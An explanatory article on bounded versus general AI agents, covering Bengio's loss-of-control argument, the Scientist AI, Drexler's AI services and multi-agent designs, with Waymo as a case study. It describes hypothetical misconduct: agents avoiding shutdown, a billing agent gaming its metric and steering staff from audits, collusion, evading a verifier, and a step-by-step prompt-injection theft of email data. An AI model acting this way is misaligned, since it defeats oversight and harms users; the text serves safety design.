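# Narrow, bounded AI agents: how much of the value of autonomous agents they capture, and how much of the risk they avoid

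## What makes an AI agent bounded, and why avoiding agency is thought safer

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and takes actions to pursue a goal, usually over several steps. A chatbot asked how to renew a passport gives instructions, while an agent given the same request fills in the form, pays the fee and books the appointment. Since about 2023, technology companies have put much of their effort into turning chatbots into agents. Some scientists think this is a mistake, at least for very capable systems, because they believe the worst dangers of advanced AI come from pursuing goals rather than from knowledge. They would rather build AI that predicts and explains but does not act.

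As a middle course, a developer can build a bounded agent, which is deliberately limited in how long it works, what job it has, what it may access or what it knows. Whether this is a good compromise depends on what agency consists of and why people think agency is dangerous.

### Agency comes in degrees

Computer scientists have never settled on one definition of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. The paper replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with four scales: autonomy (how far the system acts without direction), efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A system can be high on one scale and low on another. For example,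 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players but could only play Go.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues similarly saw no clear boundary between agents and models of the time, such as GPT-4. They used radiology to illustrate the difference. A tool that classifies scans makes a radiologist slightly faster. A more agentic tool would also compile the report and ask the patient basic follow-up questions without supervision, and could save far more time.

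General autonomous agents, at the far end of the range, can take on almost any task and pursue it for long periods with broad permissions and little supervision. Products are moving in that direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 widely used products that met its criteria at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to do most of a task without constant input, make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. Three tool calls is a low bar, so a product in the index is not necessarily a general autonomous agent.

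A non-agentic system, at the other end, answers questions or makes predictions and is not trained to bring about outcomes in the world. A weather model is a simple example.

### Three pillars, and the argument built on them

In making the safety argument, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency differently, into three pillars that are each a matter of degree.

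Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as sending email, running code or moving money. A person with locked-in syndrome, conscious but unable to move, may be very intelligent and still have no affordances.

Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match its probabilities to the data has no such preference, though it acquires one if its designer gives one class double weight. By this definition, a language model trained purely to predict human text has no goals, but developers usually add some when they tune it on human ratings. Anyone can add more by wrapping the model in a program that keeps restating an objective.

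Intelligence, the last pillar, covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI system needs all three to cause a loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop it. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A system that escapes control must favour some outcome that human control would get in the way of.
2. It must be able to find a plan that works even though people will try to stop it.
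3. It must have the means to carry out that plan.
4. So if a system has no goals, or too little intelligence, or no means of acting, it cannot bring about a loss of control by itself.

Step 1 needs the most defence, because it is not obvious why a system with an ordinary goal would come into conflict with anyone. The usual answer is that some subgoals help with almost any goal. An agent cannot finish its work if it is switched off, so a capable enough planner has a reason to avoid being switched off. It has a similar reason to gain resources. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, extend the point to long-term planning agents in general. They add that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, and conclude that governments should not let developers build such agents. Bengio co-wrote both papers, so their views are not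 independent.

The 2025 paper claims that removing a pillar deals with most categories of loss-of-control risk. A later overview, *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, comes from LawZero, the organisation where Bengio's group is building a non-agentic system of that name. It says only that removing any one pillar "substantially reduces the associated risks". The softer wording seems right, because pillars are hard to remove completely. An AI sealed inside an isolated computer still has an affordance as long as people read its output and act on it. And a user can turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. Bengio and colleagues raise both problems, and their design limits two pillars rather than one for redundancy.

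The argument is also limited to the risk that humans lose control of a system. It does not cover a person who uses a harmless predictor to plan a crime, or a system that makes serious mistakes but remains easy to switch off.

The argument is about removing a pillar entirely, so it is harder to apply to bounded agents, which keep all three pillars but have less of at least one. If risk shrank in proportion to each pillar, a modest limit would make an agent modestly safer. But risk might instead stay high until a pillar is nearly gone, or fall sharply once an agent drops below some level of competence. Bengio and colleagues offer no formula for this, so the safety of each limit has to be assessed case by case.

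### Four limits and what each one weakens

Bengio and colleagues mention three ways to make an agent less dangerous: narrowing its knowledge to one field, reducing the scope of its actions, and keeping it from planning far ahead. Developers also use a fourth, which is to give the agent a small job.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces its affordances. Software outside the model controls which files, tools and actions the agent can use, so the limit can work even if the model doesn't cooperate, provided the software has no security holes and the permitted actions are as harmless as they look.

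Limiting a model's knowledge weakens its intelligence. A model that has learned nothing about hacking or persuasion is poorly equipped to escape human control, even if it is very good at reading mammograms. This limit also reduces versatility the most, since much of the strength of current models comes from training on many subjects.

A task limit acts on goal-directedness by replacing a broad objective ("increase the clinic's income") with a small one that has a clear end ("submit this form"). If the limit is stated only in the agent's instructions, it works only as well as the model follows instructions, and it doesn't remove any preferences the model picked up in training.

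The horizon limit is harder to place. A system that plans only a few steps ahead is less capable, so part of the effect falls on intelligence. But it also touches goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires some persistent state in which to keep track of it, and an agent that stops after ten minutes and loses its memory has nowhere obvious to keep one. (Unless it can leave itself a note in a file, which is a question about permissions.)

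*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes building large systems out of many bounded agents and adds a distinction between hard and soft bounds. A permission system or a fixed computing budget is a hard bound, because the agent cannot exceed it. A training penalty for causing side effects is a soft bound, because the agent can still cause them. The paper also shows how two agents with the same goal can have quite different limits. One chess player looks up each position in a stored table of past games, while another calculates ahead with a chess engine. More memory helps only the first player and more thinking time helps only the second, so keeping both weak would mean restricting the first player's memory and the second player's thinking time.

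### Run length is not training horizon

"Short horizon" can refer to an agent's run length or its training horizon, and the safety argument depends on which is meant. Run length is how long, or for how many steps, a deployed agent works before a person intervenes. Training horizon is how far into the future an action's consequences could affect the model's reward during training.

The second idea has a simple mathematical form. In reinforcement learning, the standard way to train agents by trial and error, the model learns to choose the action that maximises the expected value of

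r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ near 1, training favours an action that looks pointless now and pays off fifty steps later. With γ at 0 every term but the first disappears, and training gives the model no reason to set anything up for the future. Researchers call this myopic training.

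A myopic training signal does not force an agent to stop early. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training agents this way, notes that they can still behave coherently over long periods, much as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a sensible paragraph. The method also lets an overseer reward a step that looks likely to be useful later, so the foresight comes from the overseer's judgement instead of from which steps turned out to work.

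The reverse combination is also possible. A company can train a model on projects where the reward arrives after hundreds of steps, then release it in a product that handles one request and shuts down. Its run length may be only a minute, but its training horizon is long, and a short run does not undo the planning habits it has already learned. Training horizon is therefore more relevant to concerns about hidden long-term goals, while run length mostly determines how much an agent can do before somebody checks on it.

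### A narrow job is not narrow competence

The word "narrow" is misused in a similar way. Strictly, a narrow agent is competent in only one domain, though it may be very capable there. Hyland and colleagues describe it as an agent that may be close to optimal on a small region of all possible goals. AlphaGo is narrow in this sense, but a general model instructed to handle only refund requests is not, even if it never handles anything else.

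The index by Staufer and colleagues shows that a product's label can easily mislead people about how narrow the product is. They left out agents confined to one domain but kept Claude Code, which its maker advertises as a programming tool, because it can do many other kinds of work by writing code. They also found that nearly all 30 products run on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A firm that builds a single-purpose agent on one of these is restricting a general model to one job. While the restrictions hold, the agent may behave like one built on a model that can do only that job. If a restriction fails, the general model may be able to do many things that the narrow model could not.

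### One insurance approval, three systems

These differences are easier to see in prior authorization, the approval that US health insurers often require before they will pay for a treatment. To get it, a clinic collects the patient's history, checks it against the insurer's rules, submits a request and deals with any questions or refusal. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) puts the volume at more than 100 million requests a year and cites a survey in which 94% of physicians reported that the procedure had delayed care. Suppose a clinic wants AI to help.

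**(a) A system that only advises** drafts the letter, and a member of staff checks and sends it. Awan and Raza tested something close to this by having three commercial models write 135 letters for 45 invented patients. Every model averaged above 97% of the available marks for medical content, and the study detected no invented clinical facts. But the letters consistently lacked things that insurers' systems need, such as billing codes and the length of time the approval should cover, so staff would still have to handle the paperwork. The main danger is that a tired employee signs a persuasive letter with an error in it. If the system runs on an ordinary chatbot, it is non-agentic only in its affordances, since developers have tuned those models towards responses that people prefer.

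**(b) An agent that may read one file and submit one form** opens the patient's record, fills in the insurer's form, sends it and stops. This saves more labour, but it removes the person who would have caught a mistake, and the mistake may be permanent. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates a health-care office in which nobody can edit or withdraw a submission. The best agent tested completed 29.3% of the prior authorization tasks. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the tasks were broader than (b)'s because an agent also had to handle the insurer's questions and appeals. Agent (b) could also send the insurer private details that the insurer didn't need, or follow an instruction that someone had hidden in the patient's file. In each case, the direct damage is limited to one patient and one form.

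**(c) An agent told to run the clinic's billing** works for months, reading every record, writing to patients and insurers, submitting claims and handling payments. If it succeeds, the clinic hands over an entire job, including the parts nobody thought to write down. An error can repeat across thousands of claims before anyone notices. If the clinic judges the agent by the money it collects, the agent can do better by exaggerating how ill patients are and steering staff away from an audit. The loss-of-control argument begins to apply here, because the agent has a lasting objective, many ways to act and a reason to prefer that nobody changes its instructions. The agent's lack of skill may offer some protection. When Chen and colleagues had agents work through all their tasks in a single session, the success rate fell to 3.8%, against 28.0% for the best agent taking them separately. A clinic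 can hardly rely on this weakness, since developers are working to remove it.

| Limit | (a) Adviser | (b) One-form agent | (c) Billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | One reply | One case, a few minutes | Months, with no fixed end |
| Task | Draft a letter | Submit one request | Run all billing |
| Permissions | None; staff act on the draft | Read one file, submit one form | Records, messages, claims, payments |
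| Knowledge | Whatever the model has learned | Whatever the model has learned | Whatever the model has learned |

The case for bounded agents, shown in the middle column, depends on two questions. The first is how much of (c)'s work for the clinic could be done by (b), or by a large number of agents like (b) working together. The second is whether (b) stays nearly as safe as (a), or has more of (c)'s dangers than its short list of permissions suggests. The bottom row is a reason to take the second question seriously. Agent (b) can access only one file and one form, but it may run on the same model as (c), with the same knowledge of hacking and persuasion and the same long training horizon.

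## The view that narrow agents are acceptable but non-agents are safer

The clinic's three systems had no limits on their knowledge. Bengio and colleagues think such limits could make some agents acceptable, because a system with knowledge of only one field would probably lack the skills to escape human control. But they think the safest AI would have no goals and take no actions, however broad its knowledge.

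### Why a narrow agent might be safe enough

AI systems limited to one field can still excel in it. They already outperform people at predicting protein shapes, playing chess and finding cancer in medical images. Bengio and colleagues conclude that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if their limited abilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They don't specify how small the risk must be or how a developer would measure it.

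They suggest two further protections. Developers could restrict the agent's actions to its field, so that a driving system can only drive and a drug-discovery system can only operate its laboratory equipment. A separate AI system could also check each action and block any that looks harmful.

The price of narrow training is versatility, partly because a specialist can't reason by analogy from other subjects. To reduce that price, Bengio and colleagues suggest having a generalist teach the specialist:

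1. Developers build a general system that has no goals.
2. They choose a field that does not involve dangerous skills such as hacking and persuasion.
3. The general system generates artificial training examples from that field.
4. Developers train a new model on those examples.

The hope is that the specialist picks up some of the generalist's skill with unfamiliar problems but none of its knowledge of other subjects. Bengio and colleagues think this would give "strong assurances" that the specialist could not escape human control by itself, even if it were far better than any human in its field.

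The recipe starts with a safe general system, which nobody has built yet. It also depends on the field not needing the dangerous skills. Reading mammograms doesn't need them, but an agent that appeals against an insurer's refusal has to write persuasively, and a programming agent that knows nothing about security flaws will write insecure programs. The recipe therefore suits scientific and medical work better than programming or office work.

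### What narrow training does not prevent

Suppose a company has one agent that only writes software and another that only writes to customers. Neither has the range of skills to cause a catastrophe alone, but together they might. Bengio and colleagues worry that such agents could collude without being programmed to. If two capable agents can each get closer to their goals by cooperating at people's expense, cooperating is the rational choice. Some companies expect to deploy billions of agents, which would create many opportunities for collusion. This argument is based on game theory rather than observed collusion, and it assumes that the agents already have goals that conflict with people's.

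A narrow agent might also find a way to build a more capable version of itself. The danger seems greatest when the agent's field is AI research, since an agent whose knowledge is limited to that field still has the skill it needs. Limiting its permissions would probably help more here than limiting its knowledge, because an agent can't train a powerful successor without a lot of computing power.

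Both risks come from systems that pursue goals, so Bengio and colleagues conclude that the safest AI is "strictly non-agentic". They also prefer non-agents because, they argue, developers can let a system with no goals learn about everything. A narrow agent, by contrast, is safe because of what it doesn't know, so it is little help with problems that span several fields.

### The Scientist AI

The non-agentic system they propose, the Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories, with more weight on the likelier ones. If the question is whether an action will cause harm, the calculation is

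P(harm) = P(T₁) × P(harm if T₁) + P(T₂) × P(harm if T₂) + …

where T₁, T₂ and so on are the competing theories. For example, suppose a driverless car comes to a row of traffic cones. According to one theory the road is closed, and driving on has a 60% chance of causing harm. According to another, workers forgot to collect the cones, and the chance is only 2%. If the theories are equally likely, the answer is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 2% = 31%. A system that simply settled on the second theory would answer 2%.

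Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the risk of harm from each action an agent proposes and block the action if that risk is above a chosen threshold. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since otherwise the agent might find a way around it.

One worry is that the Scientist AI could develop hidden goals. The group replies in part that the world model gives simpler theories a higher starting probability. Each extra bit of information in a theory halves that probability, so adding ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would divide it by 1,024. A hidden goal would also tend to make the theory's predictions worse. These are reasons to expect hidden goals to be rare, but they don't rule them out, and the group accepts that the problem needs more research.

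LawZero's 2026 version, described by Fornasiere and colleagues, divides the work differently, between a generator that suggests explanations and an estimator that judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because the generator can't do anything without its approval. Developers would train the estimator without any feedback on the effects of its answers, and would rewrite its training texts so that each claim comes with a source. For example, a model can learn that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is true, without learning the false claim as fact.

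LawZero is still building and testing the parts. Fornasiere and colleagues also expect to restrict access to prevent misuse. They think a public version could be safe if users could ask only about facts, and not about what an expert would do in their place. Otherwise, someone could ask how an expert chemist would make LSD.

The main benefit would be faster science. The Scientist AI would propose theories and identify the experiments most likely to distinguish between them. People would run the experiments and give it the results. Bengio and colleagues also hope it could help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. They would not trust an agent's advice on that question.

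Like the clinic's adviser, the Scientist AI would leave the paperwork to staff. The clinic would need an agent to automate it, perhaps with the Scientist AI as a guardrail. So even if the project succeeds, people who want AI to do work for them will still have to decide which agents are safe enough to use.

### Two other places to draw the line

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face are more concerned with how much control a user gives up to an agent than with what the agent knows. They describe five levels of autonomy. The clinic examples in the table are not from their paper.

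| Level | What the model decides | Example from a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarising a patient's file |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program follows | Sorting requests into urgent and routine |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Looking up a billing code |
| Multi-step agent | Which step to take next, and whether to continue | Filling in a form, checking it and submitting it |
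| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writing a new program to deal with an insurer's website |

Mitchell and colleagues object only to the last level of autonomy, at which an agent writes and runs its own code. Such an agent may cause security breaches that its developers never anticipated, or override human control altogether. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, stop it from communicating with outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

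To reach this view, they collected claims about agents from research, news coverage and marketing, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Risks generally increased with autonomy, partly because an early mistake can spread through all the later steps. They found "no clear benefit" from full autonomy, which seems to conflict with their expectation that assistance increases at every level of autonomy because the system needs less guidance. Their study is a structured set of judgements, so it can't show how quickly the risks grow or whether they rise sharply at the last level.

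It isn't entirely clear which agents they count as fully autonomous. Their table includes any agent that creates and runs new code, which would cover ordinary programming agents. But elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent that can only run its code in a sealed test environment.

Mitchell and colleagues' line and Bengio's can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. If the clinic's billing agent had a fixed set of tools for sending messages, submitting claims and making payments, it would be on the fourth level, below Mitchell and colleagues' line, though they would still see more risk in it than in a simpler system. Bengio and colleagues would be much more worried about it, because it combines general knowledge with a lasting goal. Mitchell and colleagues might well rule out a specialist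 agent that designs proteins and writes its own analysis programs, while Bengio and colleagues might accept it if it knew too little about the rest of the world to be dangerous.

In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. According to the essay's website, developers must not build such systems until they can guarantee that the systems are secure, and in the meantime should build what Aguirre calls "Tool AI". Tool AI can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties and people can control it.

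This resembles the three pillars, but it lists generality separately. A driverless car can be autonomous and very good at driving without being general, so it is not in the forbidden region. Neither is a highly intelligent general system that only answers questions. Aguirre thinks narrowness is valuable because it makes a system's range of behaviour predictable. For example, a chess program may make an unexpected move, but it will only play chess.

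### Driverless cars as narrow agents

Bengio and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example of agents with a limited scope, and these cars now have a long enough record to show what a narrow agent can do. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, runs cars that drive themselves to a passenger's destination. Regulators limit where the cars can go. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves an "operational design domain", meaning the places and conditions in which they may operate. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV expanded this domain in November 2025 to cover more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento.

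In September 2026, Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles, and the reduction is larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had roughly 1,025.

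Those are Waymo's own calculations, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, it counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Still, the errors would have to be very large to erase this gap.

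Freeways have been more difficult. *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025) reported that Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to get past a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. It had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's corrections had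 not solved the problem.

Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on city streets.

The cars were allowed to drive on the freeway, but they could not reliably handle the construction work there. This is a general weakness of narrow agents. People can write down an agent's permissions in advance, but they may only discover the limits of its competence when something unusual happens. Copies of the same agent are also likely to share the same blind spot, so if one car makes a mistake, the whole fleet may be prone to it.

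People can sometimes adjust the permissions as conditions change. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can declare temporary zones that driverless cars must avoid or leave, according to Sierra Daily News. This helps only if an official knows about the danger and has time to act. A guardrail like the Scientist AI could react faster, but it would have to recognise a closure that the car's software had missed.

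Even so, nobody lost control of the cars. One DMV order was enough to take them off California's freeways, and the company went further than the order required. As Bengio and colleagues would expect, a driving system lacks the general knowledge to plan resistance. The case also shows that a narrow agent can be very valuable, since it can do most of a taxi driver's job. But a dedicated driving system is worth building because driving is a single, well-defined job that millions of people want done. Fewer companies would build one for a task that only a few dozen offices need.

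### Is the line between agents and non-agents too sharp?

Critics of the Scientist AI doubt that anyone can separate understanding from acting so neatly. When Bengio and colleagues announced their paper on an online forum, one commenter called the distinction "overly sharp" and argued that a model trained to classify chess moves by quality, which sounds non-agentic, becomes a chess-playing agent if someone relabels its outputs as moves. The commenter liked the direction of the work but expected most of its safeguards to fail against a superhuman system. For instance, if several theories fit the data equally well, a superintelligent system could choose between them in a way that influences people without anyone noticing.

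Another commenter replied that agency lies on a spectrum. At one end is a system that learns by trying to raise a company's share price over several years, which will almost certainly become a powerful agent if it is competent. At the other is a system whose training depends only on its answers and not on their effects. That system might still become an agent by accident, but it is much less likely to. The critic agreed that agency is a spectrum and that the proposals probably reduce it. Bengio and colleagues also describe agency as a matter of degree, so the objection applies most strongly to the phrase "strictly non-agentic" and the confidence it conveys.

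Another objection is that any system becomes an agent once people act on its advice. The best response in the discussion was that an agent's outputs depend on the outcome it is pursuing. If people plan to do the opposite of what it recommends, a clever agent will change its recommendation to get the same result, while a system designed only to give true answers will give the same answer either way. This seems right for questions of fact. It is less reassuring if people ask for a complete plan or a program to control a robot and then use whatever they get, because the answer itself may then work like an agent.

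The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly argues that the best answer to a request for a cancer cure might include building an agent to find one. It also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without taking actions, because a correlation in existing data may have several explanations. The Scientist AI design partly addresses this, because people would run the experiments the system suggests. However, waiting for people would make it slower than an agent that runs its own experiments, so a laboratory that wants quick results may choose the agent.

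The most difficult question from the forum discussion is how much more computing power a system needs if it has no goals. Goals help a system get things done, so a system without them may need more computing power to reach the same level of ability, and the extra power may make goals more likely to appear by accident. The commenter who raised this did not know which effect would be larger, and thought the answer might depend on the ability in question. If the extra computing power needed is large enough, a small agent that can only do one job could be safer than a huge non-agentic system that is equally good at it.

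## The view that bounded agents can be combined to do most of the work

People need many different jobs done, so an agent that can do only one is of limited use. One response is to build many such agents and have them work together. A hospital can treat almost any illness, although nobody on its staff could do so alone. If bounded agents can combine in a similar way, people could have general AI without building a general agent.

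### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, develops this idea at book length. It describes superintelligence as a large pool of "comprehensive AI services" rather than the single, repeatedly self-improving agent that most earlier writing had pictured.

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. It delivers a limited result, using limited resources, in a limited time. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, puts out another, and is then finished. Knowing a lot of history, chemistry and psychology might improve its translations, but wouldn't give it anything to plan for afterwards. So Drexler limits a system's task and resources to make it safe and, unlike Bengio and colleagues, doesn't need to limit its knowledge.

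Big services are made of smaller ones. To design a new machine, for example:

1. One service talks to the customer and writes an informal description of what the customer wants.
2. Another turns the description into a technical specification, and asks the customer about anything unclear.
3. Others propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specification.
4. Others compare the best designs and screen them for problems before anyone builds one.

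Drexler notes that human engineers already divide the work in much the same way. None of the services has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

Someone will eventually want something that no existing service can do. A general agent would learn the new skill, but Drexler proposes using a set of services that develop other services. These would interpret the request, suggest ways to meet it, ask for clarification, build and test a new system, monitor its performance and upgrade it. The developer doesn't need to have the skill itself, just as an aircraft factory doesn't need to fly. The product can be fixed software rather than a system that keeps learning, and the developer can improve it from time to time using the pooled experience of every copy. Makers of self-driving cars can already learn from a whole fleet like this.

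AI research is also a collection of tasks, so AI services could gradually take it over, and each improvement would speed up the next. Drexler thought this could lead to very fast progress without any single system rewriting itself.

His case against needing a general agent goes roughly like this:

1. People value AI systems for the services they provide.
2. No single service needs every skill.
3. If people want a new service, the development services can create it.
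4. So a general agent would offer nothing of value that the services could not.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Drexler defends it by arguing that a general agent would need all the same abilities, including the ability to develop new ones. Combining them in a single agent doesn't make them easier to build, and it makes them harder to inspect.

He also argues that optimisation makes a bounded service safer. Developers who tune a system to finish its task quickly and cheaply tend to remove any computation that doesn't help with the task, so the components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a good reason to doubt that a translation program will work on elaborate plans in the background. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the program will have a flaw that needs almost no computation, such as a slight tendency to hide mistakes.

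Drexler cites companies and a 2017 translation system as evidence that dividing labour works. The system contained thousands of small networks, and a managing component chose a few of them for each fragment of text. The networks came to specialise in different features of language without anyone assigning their specialities. But they were all trained together as parts of one model, so the example shows that specialisation is efficient, not that developers can restrict each specialist separately.

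Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought a group of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Good development services would also make it easier to build a general agent, and he expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented it.

About four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. That seems fair as a description of how companies organise AI. The 2019 report had expected separate networks for recognising faces, playing Go and translating French, whereas one language model can now do a wide range of tasks. Companies still sell it as many different services, each with a narrow job, although the underlying model can do much more.

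### From services to bounded agents

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and their co-authors, whose distinction between hard and soft bounds came up earlier, build on Drexler's work. The main change is that their components are agents, which can plan, negotiate and respond to incentives. They think this is realistic, given how useful agents have become, and also an advantage, because people have long experience of managing groups of agents with contracts, audits, voting rules and reputations, but no comparable experience with one enormous model.

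They call an agent bounded, relative to a set of goals, if a constraint on its information, design, resources or available actions stops it from achieving all of those goals perfectly or makes doing so costly. A pocket calculator is close to perfect at the arithmetic it supports, but it is bounded relative to mathematics as a whole because it can't prove a theorem. By this definition every real agent, including the clinic's billing agent, is bounded relative to some goals, so the proposal depends on developers choosing the bounds deliberately.

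To choose them, a developer would compare two capability profiles. One lists how much of each ability the task needs, such as coding, planning or knowledge. The other lists how much of each ability would make harm possible. If the task needs at least *t* of some ability and harm becomes possible at *s*, the system's own level *c* should satisfy

t ≤ c < s

for every ability on the list. A general agent has trouble meeting this condition because it has to be good at everything that any of its tasks requires, and it brings all of those abilities to every task. With a collection of specialists, the developer can assemble only the ones that a particular task needs. An appeal to an insurer needs medical knowledge and persuasive writing, for instance, but no programming.

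Some tasks cannot meet the condition. Finding security flaws in order to fix them takes the same skill as finding them in order to exploit them, so *t* is at least as high as *s*. Hyland and colleagues accept that useful and dangerous abilities may be inseparable. In such cases they would give the ability to one component and the permission to use it to another.

They describe a system with several distinct roles. Hyland and colleagues suggest that a monitoring component could look for the warning signs in the table, but the clinic examples are added here for illustration.

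| Role | Example from an insurance appeal | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Decides which records and arguments the appeal needs | Arranges the work so that it avoids the verifier |
| Retriever | Fetches the relevant test results | Passes on private data that the task doesn't need |
| Coder | Writes a small program to convert the results into the insurer's format | Adds an unexplained network connection |
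| Executor | Submits the finished appeal | Acts without an approved plan |

A verifier checks the components' outputs, for example by confirming that a test result in the appeal matches the patient's record. The components can communicate only through designed interfaces, which specify what information may pass and which checks must come first. Software at an interface can log, filter, delay or block a message. In a single large model, the equivalent steps happen inside the network, where they are much harder to observe.

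A component's danger depends on its interfaces as well as its abilities. Hyland and colleagues think that a powerful planner may be acceptable if it can't carry out its plans, and that a weak executor can be dangerous if it has too many permissions. Even a narrow verifier is unsafe if it can communicate with anyone.

### How a general model can hand work to a specialist

Specialists are of little use for problems that nobody has solved before, so Hyland and colleagues would still use general models for these. They borrow a distinction from psychology between fluid intelligence, which solves new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which applies what someone has already learned. A general model would use fluid intelligence to discover a procedure, and a bounded agent would then repeat it.

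Suppose an insurer introduces a new website for appeals. A general model explores a test version of the site and works out which documents to upload and in what order. Developers turn that procedure into written instructions, a short program or training data for a small model. From then on, a specialist handles the appeals, a verifier checks its work, and the general model has no access to patients or insurers.

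After a specialist agent has followed one procedure 10,000 times, the clinic also knows its success rate, its cost and what tends to go wrong. A general model may approach the same task differently each time, which makes its failures hard to predict.

This generalist could be an existing model, unlike the goal-free teacher that Bengio and colleagues propose. But developers would have to control a general agent while it looks for the procedure, and use it again whenever the insurer changes the website. The benefit is therefore greatest for work that repeats often and changes slowly.

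### Keeping private data, untrusted content and outside communication apart

The clearest example of the safety argument concerns an assistant that reads its user's private email, browses the web and sends messages. Each of these is useful and fairly safe by itself. Security researchers call the combination the "lethal trifecta", because it lets a stranger steal the user's data without breaking into anything:

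1. The user asks the assistant to look something up.
2. The assistant opens a web page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction, such as to find the user's bank statements and send them to a certain address.
3. The model treats the hidden text as a request from the user. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.
4. The assistant searches the user's email, finds the statements and sends them.

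Only the model's judgement at step 3 could have stopped this. Hyland and colleagues would instead divide the assistant so that no component has all three ingredients. One agent reads the private email and can produce only restricted kinds of summaries. Another browses the web inside a sandbox, a sealed environment with no access to the user's data. A third sends messages but receives only approved content. A verifier checks everything that passes between them.

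The web agent can still fall for the hidden instruction, but it can't access the bank statements or send them anywhere. Theft remains possible, though one bad decision by a model is no longer enough. The instruction also has to get past the verifier to the email agent, the email agent has to obey it, and the statements have to get past the verifier again on their way out.

How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden instruction fools the web agent one time in 10, that each of the two checks misses one bad transfer in 20, and that the email agent obeys whatever reaches it. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

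1/10 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/4,000.

If the second check misses everything that the first one misses, the probability is 1/200, or 20 times higher. Hyland and colleagues make the same point in general terms and recommend using different models, data and tools for components that check one another. That may be difficult because nearly all the agent products in Staufer and colleagues' index ran on three families of models.

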